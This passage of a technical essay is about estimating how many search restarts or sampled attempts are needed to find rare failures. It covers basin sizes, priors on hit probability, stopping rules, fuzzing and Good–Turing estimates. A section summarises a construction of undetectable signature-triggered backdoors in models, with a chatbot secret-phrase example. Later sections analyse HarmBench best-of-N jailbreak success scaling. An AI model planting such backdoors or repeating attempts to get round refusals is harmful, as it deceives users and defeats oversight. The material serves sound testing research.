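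Garnier and Kallel also proposed estimating the total number of local optima from those that a sample of runs reaches. Albrecht, Lane and Steinhöfel tested this in *Estimating the Number of Local Maxima for k-SAT Instances*, using logic puzzles small enough to check completely and scoring each input by how many of the puzzle's conditions it satisfies. One puzzle with 20 variables had 213 local optima. After 16,384 runs had found 157 of them, the method estimated a total of 67.

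An estimate below the number of optima already found can't be right. They probably misapplied the method. Their formula gives the expected number of optima that exactly j runs reach, but they describe comparing it with the number of different optima found in the first j runs. Their other test came within 15% of the true counts, but it only tried values within 20% of the true ratio of runs to optima, so its estimates could hardly have been far off. Neither test is much evidence of how well the model fits. Their fitted γ of about 0.1 would mean extremely unequal basins, but in the small-puzzle test 0.1 was also the lowest value they allowed.

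In a large space, nobody can check such estimates against the true basin sizes. *Estimating Attraction Basin Sizes of Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Elorza Deias, Mendiburu Alberro and Lozano Alonso, 2018) notes that calculating these sizes exhaustively is computationally intractable, so researchers have to sample. Sampling can estimate the sizes of the basins it finds, but it may miss the one that matters to a tester.

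### One failing input with no slope around it

In the worst case for a black-box search, exactly one of N inputs fails and all the others return the same severity. Until the search finds the failing input, every query returns the same result, so choosing queries based on earlier results works no better than fixing the list in advance.

If the target is equally likely to be any of the N inputs, q different queries include it with probability q/N. A search without repeats therefore needs (N + 1)/2 queries on average, and 0.95N for a 5% miss probability. Randomising the order doesn't help, because every order has the same average performance. Independent random draws can repeat inputs, so they need N queries on average and about 3N for a 5% miss probability.

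Suppose a chatbot misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret phrase of four words, in order, from a list of 10,000. There are 10¹⁶ possible phrases. At a million queries per second, trying them one by one would take about 160 years on average. But if the tester could see a small change in the output for each correct word in its place, they could find the words one at a time, with at most 40,000 queries.

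Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that someone who trains a model can deliberately build in a target like this. Their construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier, and the check treats fine details of the input as a message and its signature. The classifier gives whatever answer the trainer chose if the signature is valid, and behaves normally otherwise.

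The trainer, who holds the key, can turn an ordinary input into a trigger by changing it slightly. An efficient test that only queries the model without the key has a negligible probability of finding even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, because finding one would amount to forging a signature. So triggers can lie close to ordinary inputs while θ is practically zero, and a smarter search algorithm helps no more than extra restarts.

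The proof assumes that secure signature schemes exist, meaning that no algorithm can forge signatures in a reasonable time. "Efficient" rules out a tester with unlimited computing power, who could try every input. The tester must also see only inputs and outputs, because someone who inspected this particular model might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also give constructions that resist inspection, but only for certain kinds of training and under further assumptions. The theorem is about sabotage by a trainer, so it is not evidence that accidental failures are equally well hidden.

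### What a limit on steepness buys

Severity can't have isolated spikes if its rate of change is limited. A tester who knows this limit (the Lipschitz constant C) can rule out failures with a finite number of measurements.

For example, suppose that severity and each of d parameters run from 0 to 1, and that moving every parameter by at most h changes severity by at most 2h. A grid with ten evenly spaced values per parameter can put every setting within 0.05 of a measured one in each parameter, so no setting can be more than 0.1 worse than the nearest measured one. If failure means a severity above 0.8 and no measurement exceeds 0.7, the system is guaranteed to have no failures in this space. This guarantee takes ten measurements for one parameter, 10 billion for ten and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred.

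Devroye gives a random version of this. Each measurement that falls short of the best value so far by some gap g rules out a ball of radius g/C around it, because nothing inside that ball can beat the best value. The next draw comes from the remaining region. After enough draws, the probability that the best value found is more than ε from the true optimum is at most e^(−Kεᵈn), where n is the number of draws and K depends on C and d. In ten dimensions, halving ε therefore multiplies the number of draws this bound requires by 1,024. Devroye cites comparisons suggesting that random search beats a grid on average above six dimensions, but the number of measurements needed grows exponentially with dimension for both.

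The constant has to come from knowledge of the system. Devroye warns that a search that estimates it from the values seen so far may fail to converge to the optimum. On the line of 100 inputs, severity changes by at most 2 per step almost everywhere outside the basin of the worst peak. A tester who took 2 as the limit and measured a severity of 40 at input 75 would conclude that the severity at input 78 could not exceed 46, but it is 95.

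### Why no number of restarts works everywhere

Multistart eventually finds the optimum under mild conditions. *Efficient Multi-Start Strategies for Local Search Algorithms* (2014) points out that with uniform starts, the best value converges to the maximum with probability 1, because the search is at worst random. But this doesn't bound how long the search takes, and Baritompa and Stephens's result means that no fixed n is enough for every landscape. For example, if the worst peak's basin fills 1/(100n) of the space, n runs miss it at least 99% of the time.

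Setting a run budget therefore requires the kind of lower limit on basin size that Törn mentions. If the basin covers at least a share s of the space, about 3/s runs are enough to keep the probability of missing it to 5%. Excluding regions where failures can't occur reduces the number of runs needed, because it makes s larger.

The findings about basin sizes suggest another way to get a lower limit on θ. If there are at most N optima and the worst one has at least an average-sized basin, then θ is at least 1/N and 3N runs are enough. On an NK landscape with 50 optima, that would be about 150 runs. But the height of a peak and the size of its basin are only correlated, so the worst peak can still have a smaller basin than average. The line of 100 inputs has four peaks, so by this rule θ is at least 0.25 and 11 runs are enough. The real θ is 0.05, and 11 runs miss the worst peak 57% of the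 time.

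## What happens when the hit probability is unknown

A tester who has no reliable lower limit on θ may still have a view on which values are plausible. Hu and colleagues therefore treat θ as a random quantity with a density f(θ), called a prior. They think of the function being searched as one of many that the method might have to handle, each with its own θ. The average miss probability after n runs is then

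M(n) = ∫₀¹ (1 − θ)ⁿ f(θ) dθ.

M(n), the probability that n runs all miss, is the average of the miss probabilities for each fixed θ, weighted by how plausible that θ is. For example, if θ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.01, ten runs all miss with probability 0.1% when θ is 0.5 and 90% when it is 0.01, so M(10) is about 45%. Averaging the two values of θ first gives 0.255, and the fixed-θ formula then gives a miss probability of only 5%. Averaging θ first never overstates the miss probability and usually understates it, because most of the misses come from the low values of θ.

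### A uniform prior

If every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the integral is

M(n) = 1/(n + 1).

Reducing the miss probability to 5% takes 19 runs, reducing it to 1% takes 99, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 999. If θ were known, going from 5% to 1% would take about 50% more runs. Here it takes about five times as many, because the early runs find the easy targets and most searches that have still found nothing have a very small θ.

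The mean number of runs is useless for planning under this prior because it is the average of 1/θ, which is infinite, even though half of all searches hit the target on their first run.

The prior also lets a tester say how probable it is that θ lies below a given bound after n empty runs. After 99 empty runs, a tester who started with the uniform prior should be 95% sure that θ is below 0.0295. The rule of three gives almost the same bound, 3/99 = 0.0303. The chance that the next run hits is 1/(n + 2), or 1 in 101.

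However, a uniform prior is a strong assumption. It implies a 50% chance that more than half of all runs reach the target, which few testers would believe about a rare failure.

### Why the smallest values of θ matter most

If the hit probability θ is at least a, a search of n runs misses with probability at most (1 − a)ⁿ. The average miss probability has the same bound for any such prior, so it falls at least geometrically with n. With a = 0.01, 459 runs are always enough to keep the miss probability at or below 1%.

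Hu and colleagues show that if θ is uniform between a and 1, the average probability that all n runs miss is (1 − a)ⁿ/(n + 1). With a = 0.01, reducing this to 1% takes 56 runs, compared with 99 when a = 0. The lower limit saves far more runs when the target is smaller, since reaching 1 in 10,000 takes 338 runs instead of 9,999.

A very small a gives little help at realistic budgets. Suppose that θ lies between one in a million and 1, with each tenfold range equally plausible. The average miss probability is then about 46% after 1,000 runs and 29% after 10,000. Each further tenfold increase in n lowers it by about 17 percentage points, and it starts to decay geometrically only when n is around a million.

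If θ can be arbitrarily small, how fast M(n) decays depends on how much of the prior lies near zero. Hu and colleagues consider prior densities that behave like θˢ near zero, and show that M(n) falls no faster than n^−(s+1). After n runs, the search has almost certainly hit a target with θ well above 1/n, but there is a good chance it has missed one with θ below 1/n. The share of the prior below 1/n is proportional to n^−(s+1), so M(n) can't be much smaller than that.

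Their upper bound is slightly looser, with M(n) falling at least as fast as n^−(s+1−ε) for any small positive ε. They state both results for s of zero or more. The proofs also work for s between −1 and 0, where the density rises without limit towards zero, and this case matters for language models.

We call t = s + 1 the tail exponent. The probability of a miss falls like n^−t, and a smaller t means the prior puts more weight near zero. The uniform prior has t = 1.

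### After n empty runs, another n

Now suppose that a target exists and that n runs have missed it. The chance that another n runs find it is

1 − M(2n)/M(n).

Under the uniform prior, the chance that another n runs produce a hit after n empty runs is n/(2n + 1), just under one half. After 100 empty runs, another 100 have a 49.8% chance of a hit. Using the upper bound on θ as an estimate would give 95%, which is too high.

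The same calculation works for other tails. Once n is large, M(2n) is about 2^−t times M(n), so the chance is about 1 − 2^−t. The table uses priors with density tθ^(t−1).

| Tail exponent t | Share of the prior below θ = 0.01 | Runs for a 5% miss probability | Runs for a 1% miss probability | Chance that n more runs hit after n misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01% | 5 | 13 | 75% |
| 1 (uniform) | 1% | 19 | 99 | 50% |
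| 0.5 | 10% | 314 | 7,854 | 29% |
| 0.2 | 40% | about 2.1 million | about 6.5 billion | 13% |

Doubling the number of runs after a search finds nothing is therefore a weak check when very small values of θ are plausible. A 95% chance of finding a target that n runs have missed requires about 20^(1/t) × n runs in total, which is 20n under the uniform prior and 400n for t = 0.5.

All of these figures assume that a target exists. Suppose instead that the tester began with even odds that one does. After 99 empty runs, the probability that a target exists is 1% under the uniform prior, 8% for t = 0.5 and 27% for t = 0.2. The chance that another 99 runs find a target is then about 0.5% under the uniform prior and 3.5% for t = 0.2. More prior weight near zero makes an existing target harder to find, but it also makes empty runs weaker evidence that there is no target.

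The argument also needs a target that the tester can recognise, such as a severity above a threshold. If the target is the global optimum, M(n) still gives the chance, before the search starts, that n runs will miss it. But runs that miss it still return local optima, which are themselves informative.

### The same law in language-model data

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reached the same mathematics in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, starting from a puzzle in test results. If a language model solves a problem with probability θ on each attempt, the chance that n independent attempts all fail should shrink exponentially with n. But earlier experiments had averaged the chance of at least one success in n attempts over many problems, and found that the negative logarithm of this average falls as a power law, roughly like n^−t. When nearly all problems are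 solved, that negative logarithm almost equals the average chance that all n attempts fail.

They checked this on two sets of data. One covered the Pythia models, a family of small open language models, on 128 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. The other covered several commercial models and Meta's Llama 3 8B on 159 prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, where a success means the model complied. The negative log success rate fell exponentially on each problem and prompt, and the averages followed power laws for every model except Llama 3 8B.

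This happens because the problems differ in their success rate, θ. A few have such a low θ that they keep failing long after the others have succeeded, so the average depends more and more on them as attempts accumulate.

Two theorems make this exact. If the density of single-attempt success rates behaves like Cθ^(t−1) near zero, the negative log of the average success rate approaches CΓ(t)n^−t, where Γ is the gamma function. This result also closes the small gap between the two bounds of Hu and colleagues, under a slightly stronger assumption about the density. Conversely, if the average follows a power law with exponent t, the density must have this form near zero, provided that it is well behaved there and that no share of the problems has a success rate of exactly zero.

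Llama 3 8B also fits the theory. Each of the 159 prompts succeeded at least once within the limit on attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues find no heavy tail of very low success rates for this model, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law. This resembles the case where θ cannot fall below some a.

No finite benchmark can follow a power law forever. If the lowest success rate among 128 problems is above zero, the average failure rate must eventually fall exponentially with the number of attempts, and if it is zero, the average failure rate can never fall below 1/128. The power law describes a population of problems, or the range of attempts over which many hard problems are still unsolved.

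The fitted exponents range from 0.19 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.49 for GPT-4o mini. If those tails continued, doubling an already large number of attempts would solve only 13% to 29% of the remaining problems. Within the range of the data, the smallest model gains even less. Its fitted curve leaves about 74% of problems unsolved after 10,000 attempts and implies that another 10,000 would solve only 6.5% of those.

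The data show that a uniform prior can be far too optimistic, but they don't justify using these exponents as a prior for every failure search. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two reasons for the tails that have little to do with the models: benchmark designers deliberately choose problems with a spread of difficulty, and researchers are more likely to pay attention to results that form a neat power law.

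### Estimating the tail from fewer attempts

Researchers usually estimate the exponent by plotting the average success rate against the number of attempts on logarithmic scales and fitting a straight line. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit the distribution of single-attempt success rates. A problem with no success in 100 attempts may have any rate well below 1%, so they sort the observed rates into bins and choose the distribution that best matches the number of problems in each bin, including the lowest bin. They then calculate the exponent from the shape of the fitted distribution near zero.

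They report that their method has about a tenth of the relative error of the straight-line fit, which they equate to needing two to four orders of magnitude less compute. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as much data, which is the bottom of that range. They made the comparison on synthetic data because they knew the true exponent only there. On real data, they showed that the two methods give similar exponents when both use all the available data. The agreement was weaker for HarmBench, probably because those experiments stopped at the first success on each prompt, or after 10,000 attempts.

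Several of the same researchers soon found flaws in the binned fit (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*). In a simulation of 10,000 problems with uniformly distributed success rates and 100 attempts at each, the fit put too much weight near zero. On real benchmarks, it consistently underestimated success at large numbers of attempts, although it still did better than the straight-line fit, which sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

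They also explain why extrapolating a straight line can mislead even with perfect data. Suppose the average miss probability after n attempts is 0.99/n + 0.01/n^0.2. For the first hundred attempts or so, it looks much like 1/n. After about 310 attempts, the second term, which shrinks more slowly, is larger, and misses become much harder to eliminate than the early slope suggests.

Their replacement does not use bins. It assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, and fits it directly to the number of successes and attempts on each problem (a beta-binomial fit). It also gives each new attempt to a problem with the fewest successes so far, because a forecast for 1,000 attempts is practically the same whether a problem's success rate is 25% or 75%. For a simpler estimator, Kazdan and colleagues derive the allocation that minimises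 the variance. This allocation gives the most attempts to problems with a success rate θ near 1/(2N), where N is the number of attempts in the forecast, or 1 in 2,000 for N = 1,000.

With 10,000 attempts in total, their forecasts came closer than the older methods to the success rates measured from 10,000 attempts on every problem. They acknowledge that their data cannot measure success rates below about 1 in 10,000, and that AI companies need forecasts for far more attempts.

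Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the same kind of fit to estimate t, but start the forecast from the miss rate observed after n attempts:

M(N) ≈ M(n) × (n/N)^t.

Setting N = 2n gives the earlier doubling result. One test used 100 attempts on each of 159 HarmBench prompts to forecast the success rate after 1,000 attempts. Across 12 combinations of attack method, model and grader, the average error was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler forecast, which assumed that each prompt's true success rate equalled its observed rate, was off by 12.04 points. It assumes that a prompt with no success in 100 attempts can never succeed.

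The formula given by Feng and colleagues implies that success climbs slowly when t is small. If half the prompts are still unsolved after n attempts, reducing that to 5% takes 10 times as many attempts with t = 1 and 100 times as many with t = 0.5. This contradicts their statement that success climbs quickly when t is small, so that a modest number of attempts gives a high success rate.

### What n attempts per problem cannot show

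An accurate forecast at ten times the observed number of attempts doesn't establish the shape of the tail. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that n attempts per problem generally cannot determine the average success rate for any larger number of attempts, even with an unlimited supply of problems. The success counts determine only the first n moments of the distribution of θ (the averages of θ, θ², and so on up to θⁿ), and different distributions can share all of them.

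For n = 64 attempts per problem, a distribution with finitely many success rates can produce exactly the same pattern of counts as a uniform one. As n grows, the miss rate keeps falling like 1/(n + 1) under the uniform distribution, but eventually falls exponentially under the other. Testing more problems at 64 attempts each cannot distinguish the two distributions, though making more attempts per problem could.

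They then measured how much this matters, using public records of 10,000 attempts per problem by two versions of Llama 3. GSM8K is a benchmark of school mathematics, and CodeContests is a benchmark of competitive programming. The table gives the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts, and the range of shares consistent with the success counts from 16 or 64 attempts, assuming unlimited problems of the same kind.

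| Benchmark and model | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, 70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, 70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, 70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

The narrow ranges in the last column leave out ordinary sampling error. With only 128 problems and 16 attempts at each, a typical 95% interval for the 8B model on MATH runs from almost zero to 42% when calculated from just the number of problems with no success.

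The beta-binomial forecast does worst on GSM8K, where the success rates look most harmless. The model solves one of the 127 problems in only 13 of 10,000 attempts, and it solves every other problem more than 20% of the time. Almost all the failures after 1,000 attempts come from that one problem. A smooth curve fitted to the counts from 64 attempts gives hardly any weight to success rates that low, and it predicts that 0.001% of problems will remain unsolved. That is at least 85 times too low, even though Singh and Singh removed the sampling error from the counts. An isolated hard problem like this is the worrying case for a tester looking for a rare failure, and a prior learned from many easier targets may give it almost no weight.

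Singh and Singh also give a bound that needs no prior. If a share q of problems remains unsolved after n attempts, the share after 2n attempts lies between q² and q. It equals q² only if every problem has the same θ. For restart searches, this means that if n runs find the target in 90% of comparable systems, another n runs will find it in at most 90% of the remaining systems, and possibly in none.

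## Deciding when to stop from the optima already found

A run that misses the target still ends at a local optimum, so a tester can record these optima and check whether they repeat. If 50 runs have found only five optima, they would probably have found a sixth if it had a large basin. If all 50 ended at different optima, the next run will very likely find another new one.

### Estimating how many optima there are

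Zieliński turned this idea into a statistical estimate in 1981, and Boender and Rinnooy Kan, in *Bayesian Stopping Rules for Multistart Global Optimization Methods* (1985), built stopping rules on it. Suppose that the landscape has k local optima and that a run ends at optimum i with probability θᵢ, the share of starting points in its basin. Then n independent runs are like n rolls of a loaded die with k faces. The multinomial formula gives the probability that they end at the k optima n₁, n₂, …, nₖ times:

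n!/(n₁! × n₂! × … × nₖ!) × θ₁^n₁ × θ₂^n₂ × … × θₖ^nₖ.

The tester can't apply this directly, because they don't know how many faces have never come up. If eight runs find one optimum five times, another twice and a third once, the die might have three faces, or six faces, three of which haven't come up. Boender and Rinnooy Kan therefore add up the probabilities of all the ways to assign the observed counts to the k optima.

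The usual next step would be maximum likelihood, which picks the k and the basin sizes that make the record most probable. If every run ends at the same optimum, the estimate of k is one, because a landscape with a single optimum makes that record certain. If no optimum repeats, the estimate is infinite, because more and smaller basins always make repeats less likely. After two runs, these are the only possible estimates. Boender and Rinnooy Kan write that the estimate is infinite whatever the runs find, but this is not true when every run ends at the same optimum.

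They use a prior instead. Every k from 1 upwards is equally likely, and for a given k, so is every way of dividing the starting points among the basins. (This is the γ = 1 case of Garnier and Kallel's model of unequal basins.) If n runs have found w different optima, combining the prior with the record gives three results:

- The expected number of optima is w(n − 1)/(n − w − 2).
- The expected share of starting points in the basins found so far is (n − w − 1)(n + w)/(n(n − 1)).
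- The probability that no optimum is missing is the product of (n − 1 − i)/(n − 1 + i) for i from 1 to w.

These hold once n is at least w + 3. They depend only on n and w, not on how often each optimum came up.

If 50 runs find five optima, the expected total is 5 × 49/43 = 5.7. The known basins cover an estimated 44 × 55/(50 × 49) = 98.8% of the starting points, which is also the chance that the next run ends at a known optimum. The chance that the runs have found every optimum is only 54%, with a 30% chance that exactly one is missing and a 16% chance that two or more are.

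Coverage can be high even when the list of optima is unlikely to be complete, because any basins the runs have missed are probably small. If at least one optimum is missing, the missing basins together cover about 2.7% of the starting points on average. A rare worst case has this kind of small basin, so 98.8% coverage is not a good reason to think the runs have found it.

### A budget that grows with the square of the optima

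The simplest rule in the paper stops when the expected number of optima, rounded to a whole number, equals w. The expected number exceeds w by w(w + 1)/(n − w − 2). Setting this to at most one half gives

n ≥ 2w² + 3w + 2.

With five optima the rule asks for 67 runs, so the search above would continue after its 50th.

| Optima found (w) | Runs before stopping | Estimated share of starts not covered | Probability that no optimum is missing |
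|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4.8% | 71% |
| 3 | 29 | 1.5% | 65% |
| 5 | 67 | 0.7% | 63% |
| 10 | 232 | 0.2% | 62% |
| 50 | 5,152 | 0.01% | 61% |

For large w, the probability that the list of optima is complete when the rule stops approaches e^(−1/2), or about 61%, so the chance that at least one optimum is missing is almost 40%.

The stopping rule also requires far more runs than basins of equal size would need. *Avoiding Redundant Restarts in Multimodal Global Optimization* (de Nobel, Vermetten and colleagues, 2024) applies the coupon-collector formula to restarts, which gives an average of q(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/q) runs to find q equally likely optima. For 50 optima that is 225 runs, compared with 5,152 under the stopping rule. The difference comes from the rule's prior, which treats every division of the starting points among the basins as equally likely. Under that prior, the smallest of k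 basins covers 1/k² of the starting points on average, or one in 2,500 for 50 optima, so the number of runs has to grow with the square of w.

### Putting a price on a missed optimum

Rounding ignores the effort each run takes and how much a missing optimum matters. Boender and Rinnooy Kan therefore use a loss equal to 1 for each run plus a penalty for stopping too early, and they consider four versions of the penalty. The table applies their formulas, with the constants from their tests, to the search with 50 runs and five optima.

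| Penalty for stopping | Expected penalty now | Expected reduction from one more run |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 if any optimum is missing | 459 | 5.3 |
| 100 for each missing optimum | 70 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 × the fraction of optima missing | 102 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 × the share of starts not covered | 12 | 0.4 |

Another run costs 1, so it is worth making under every penalty except the one on uncovered starts.

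Looking only one run ahead can end a search too soon, because one more run may not be worth doing when several more would be. For three of the penalties, Boender and Rinnooy Kan prove that after some number of runs, another is never worth doing. They then work backwards from that number to find the best decision for every combination of n and w. No such number exists for the penalty per missing optimum, so they look one run ahead and continue while the chance of a new optimum exceeds 1 in 100. That search may never end on a landscape with a great many optima.

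The tests of these rules used seven standard functions with between two and ten minima. Finding each new minimum required roughly doubling the number of runs. The rule that penalises uncovered starts ended the searches first, and the rule with a fixed penalty for an incomplete list ended them last. On Shekel-10, which has four parameters and ten minima, only the fixed penalty kept the search going long enough to find the remaining minimum, but that search ran for about twice as long as necessary.

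In a failure search, the expected fraction of optima missing after n runs have found w optima, w/(n − 1), is also the chance that the runs have missed the worst one, if each optimum is equally likely to be the worst whatever the size of its basin. For 50 runs and five optima, that chance is about 10%. Reducing it to 5% takes 20w + 1 runs, which is 101 for five optima and 1,001 for 50. This budget grows only in proportion to w because it allows the search to miss a few optima, as long as the worst is unlikely to be one of them. The estimate still relies on the same prior over basin sizes.

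### The Good–Turing estimate

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run will find a new optimum doesn't require a prior. It is the number of optima that exactly one run has found, divided by the number of runs. Alan Turing developed it while breaking the German navy's Enigma codes, according to *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*.

*Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) explains the estimator as a leave-one-out test. The test removes each of the n runs in turn and checks whether any of the other n − 1 runs found the same optimum. The share of runs whose optimum no other run found equals, on average, the chance of finding a new optimum after n − 1 runs.

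Suppose the 50 runs found the five optima 22, 15, 8, 4 and 1 times. The Good–Turing estimate is then 1/50, or 2%, compared with 1.2% from Boender and Rinnooy Kan's formula. If the rarest optimum had come up twice and the most common one 21 times, Good–Turing would give zero, while the other formula would still give 1.2%. An estimate of zero means only that each known optimum has come up at least twice, so undiscovered optima may remain.

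Software testers use the same estimate for fuzzing, which feeds a program many automatically generated inputs and watches for faults. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares a fuzzer to an ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest. Each input is an insect, and its species might be the path it takes through the program. A new bug counts as a new species, so the chance that the next input reveals a new bug is at most the chance that it belongs to a new species. A client could ask for this bound to fall below 1 in 100 million, and the tester could estimate how many more inputs that would take.

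The estimate can also be badly wrong when one input exercises many pieces of code at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of a program with a long, rarely used branch. When the 100th input enters it, the number of code elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Good–Turing then estimates the probability of a discovery as 10.21, which is above the maximum of 1. They instead count the inputs that exercise at least one of these elements. Only three of the 100 do, which gives an estimate of 3%.

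The corrected count worked well on Freetype2, one of the real programs in the study. After 24 hours of fuzzing, 425 code elements had appeared only once, but they came from just 59 inputs. When the fuzzer ran as many inputs again as in those 24 hours, 58 of the new inputs reached new code. Across eight programs, the corrected estimate had a median error one-fifth as large as Good–Turing's. A restart search doesn't need the correction, since each run ends at only one optimum.

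Lee and Böhme avoid reporting a risk of zero by treating a count of zero as one, which makes the estimate 1/n. The same estimate is a sensible minimum for restart searches, although the rule of three would allow for a basin three times as large.

Each of these estimates applies only to the search method used. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits its claim about remaining risk to attackers with similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient fuzzer. A better local search can enlarge the basin of a failure that the tester's runs always missed. The estimates also assume independent draws from a fixed distribution, but many fuzzers build new inputs from their earlier discoveries. Lee and Böhme note that plain Good–Turing then underestimates the chance of reaching new code.

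### The rising cost of each discovery

If species i has probability pᵢ of appearing in one input, n inputs discover an expected

S(n) = Σ[1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

species. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, use this formula to explain a pattern in more than four CPU-years of fuzzing on almost 300 programs. In a fixed amount of time, the number of additional discoveries grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of machines, or more slowly. So if doubling the machines finds one more bug, the next one takes another doubling.

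The formula predicts this when the pᵢ are spread evenly over many powers of ten. Each tenfold increase in inputs then reveals about the same number of new species. The same logarithmic pattern appeared earlier, under the prior that treats every tenfold range of θ as equally plausible.

They also report that twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time. This is true by construction, because they divided the times in one machine's logs by the number of machines, assuming no overhead, instead of running more machines. The logarithmic growth is a real finding, because it depends on when the discoveries came.

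In Böhme and Falk's example, a company fuzzes its software on 100 times as many machines as before and finds five new bugs. If discoveries grow with the logarithm of the number of machines, doubling the machines from there should add 5 × log 2/log 100, or about 0.75 bugs. But Böhme and Falk give an attacker with twice the company's machines a chance of about 15% or less of finding an unknown bug. That figure equals log 2/log 100, so they seem to have left out the factor of five, which makes their estimate of the attacker's chance much too low.

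### Rules that wait for a quiet period

Lagaris and Tsoulos, in *Stopping Rules for Box-Constrained Stochastic Global Optimization*, propose three rules that share one idea. Each tracks a quantity that settles down as runs accumulate, and stops when its variance has fallen to half of what it was at the last discovery. (The half is adjustable.) The quantities are:

- **Double box:** The search draws points from a box with twice the volume of the real search space and discards those that fall outside that space. It tracks the share that fall inside, which approaches one half.
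- **Observables:** It compares how often each optimum has come up with how often it should have, given the frequencies so far.
- **Expected minimizers:** It uses the observed frequencies to calculate how many different optima that many runs should find.

The double-box variance depends only on the random points, not on the function. It shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/n, so the search stops when it has run for a little more than twice as long as it took to find its newest optimum.

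They compared these rules with Boender and Rinnooy Kan's rounding rule on 21 test functions, running 100 searches with each. The table shows the average numbers of minima found and function evaluations used for four of the test functions. GKLS is a family of functions whose number of minima can be chosen.

| Function | Minima | Rounding rule | Double box | Expected minimizers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
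| Shekel-10 | 10 | 10 for 10,611 | 10 for 36,838 | 10 for 12,751 |
| Test2N, 7 parameters | 128 | 128 for 1.4 million | 128 for 117,953 | 128 for 41,981 |
| Shubert | 400 | 400 for 8.0 million | 400 for 577,738 | 400 for 212,353 |
| GKLS, 4 parameters | 100 | 12 for 7,816 | 95 for 8.6 million | 93 for 6.4 million |

The Test2N basins are nearly equal in size, so about 700 runs should find all 128 minima on average, but the rounding rule requires 33,154 runs before stopping. Each extra parameter doubles the number of minima, which roughly quadruples the number of runs required. With ten parameters, the rule would require 2.1 million runs.

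On GKLS the same rule stops far too early. A search that has found 12 minima stops after 326 runs under the formula, when the estimated share of uncovered starts is 0.15%. That estimate may be about right, because the other 88 minima could all fit into a tiny part of the space. The other two rules in the table found most of them, but used over 800 times as many evaluations.

The double-box rule did well on GKLS because there was always another, slightly smaller basin to find, and each discovery delayed stopping. If there is a single tiny basin among several large ones, there are no intermediate basins to prolong the search, so the rule may stop before finding the tiny one.

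### Runs that end where earlier ones did

De Nobel and colleagues treat a restart as wasted if it ends at a local minimum that an earlier restart already found. In their example, which used CMA-ES on a function with four minima, this happened in eight of the 12 restarts. They then measured how much of the budget such repeats use on standard test functions, leaving out repeats that end at the global optimum. The share was highest on functions with many optima and no overall slope towards the best one. It rose with the number of parameters on some functions and fell on others.

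They also tried to prevent repeats by forbidding the search to sample near optima it had already found. Fewer runs repeated, but performance got worse on some functions whose overall shape leads towards the optimum, probably because the forbidden regions kept the search away from it. Preventing repeats also rules out Good–Turing and the formulas of Boender and Rinnooy Kan, which need runs that are free to repeat. If the search can't return to a known optimum, a lack of repeats is no evidence of how many optima remain.

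The tester also has to decide whether two endpoints are the same optimum. De Nobel and colleagues check up to ten points on the straight line between them, and treat the endpoints as separate if any of those points is at least as bad as the worse of the two. The test can fail on a plateau, and one function with plateaus showed unexpectedly many repeats. For a chatbot, the tester would have to judge whether two harmful replies are instances of the same failure.

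### A worst case in a tiny basin

Suppose that four large basins of equal size cover almost the whole space, and that one start in a million falls in the basin of the worst case. After 1,000 runs, the tester has almost certainly found the four ordinary optima about 250 times each. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run finds a new optimum is then zero, and Boender and Rinnooy Kan's formula gives a 98% probability that no optimum is missing, but the chance that any run found the worst case is 0.1%.

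The 98% comes mostly from the prior. For a landscape with five optima, the prior divides the starting points among the basins uniformly at random. This gives only about a 1 in 50,000 chance that any basin is as small as one in a million, so the prior had nearly ruled out this landscape before the first run. The prior's influence fades as runs accumulate, as Boender and Rinnooy Kan expect, but only for basins that the runs can reach. The record contains almost no information about a basin much smaller than 1/n, so the probability that one exists still depends mostly on the prior.

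The coverage estimates are accurate here. The four known basins contain 99.9999% of the starting points, so the next run will almost certainly end in one of them. But coverage is not the chance of having found the worst case. The two are related if severe failures tend to have large basins, as high peaks do on NK landscapes, but we cannot tell from the counts whether that holds for the system under test.

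On the line of 100 inputs, the rounding rule misses the worst peak about 23% of the time, even though that peak's basin covers 5% of the inputs. This is usually because the rule stops after 29 runs that have found only the other three peaks.

In searches with many parameters, often no optimum repeats. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run finds a new optimum is then 100%, and Boender and Rinnooy Kan's formulas don't apply. The runs still give a lower limit on the number of optima. If there are N basins of equal size, the chance that n runs all end in different ones is about e^(−n²/(2N)), which is below 5% when N is less than n²/6. Unequal basins make repeats more likely, so the limit holds for them too. A thousand runs without a repeat therefore suggest at least 167,000 optima. If the worst optimum has a basin of average size, hitting it with 95% probability takes at least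 500,000 runs.

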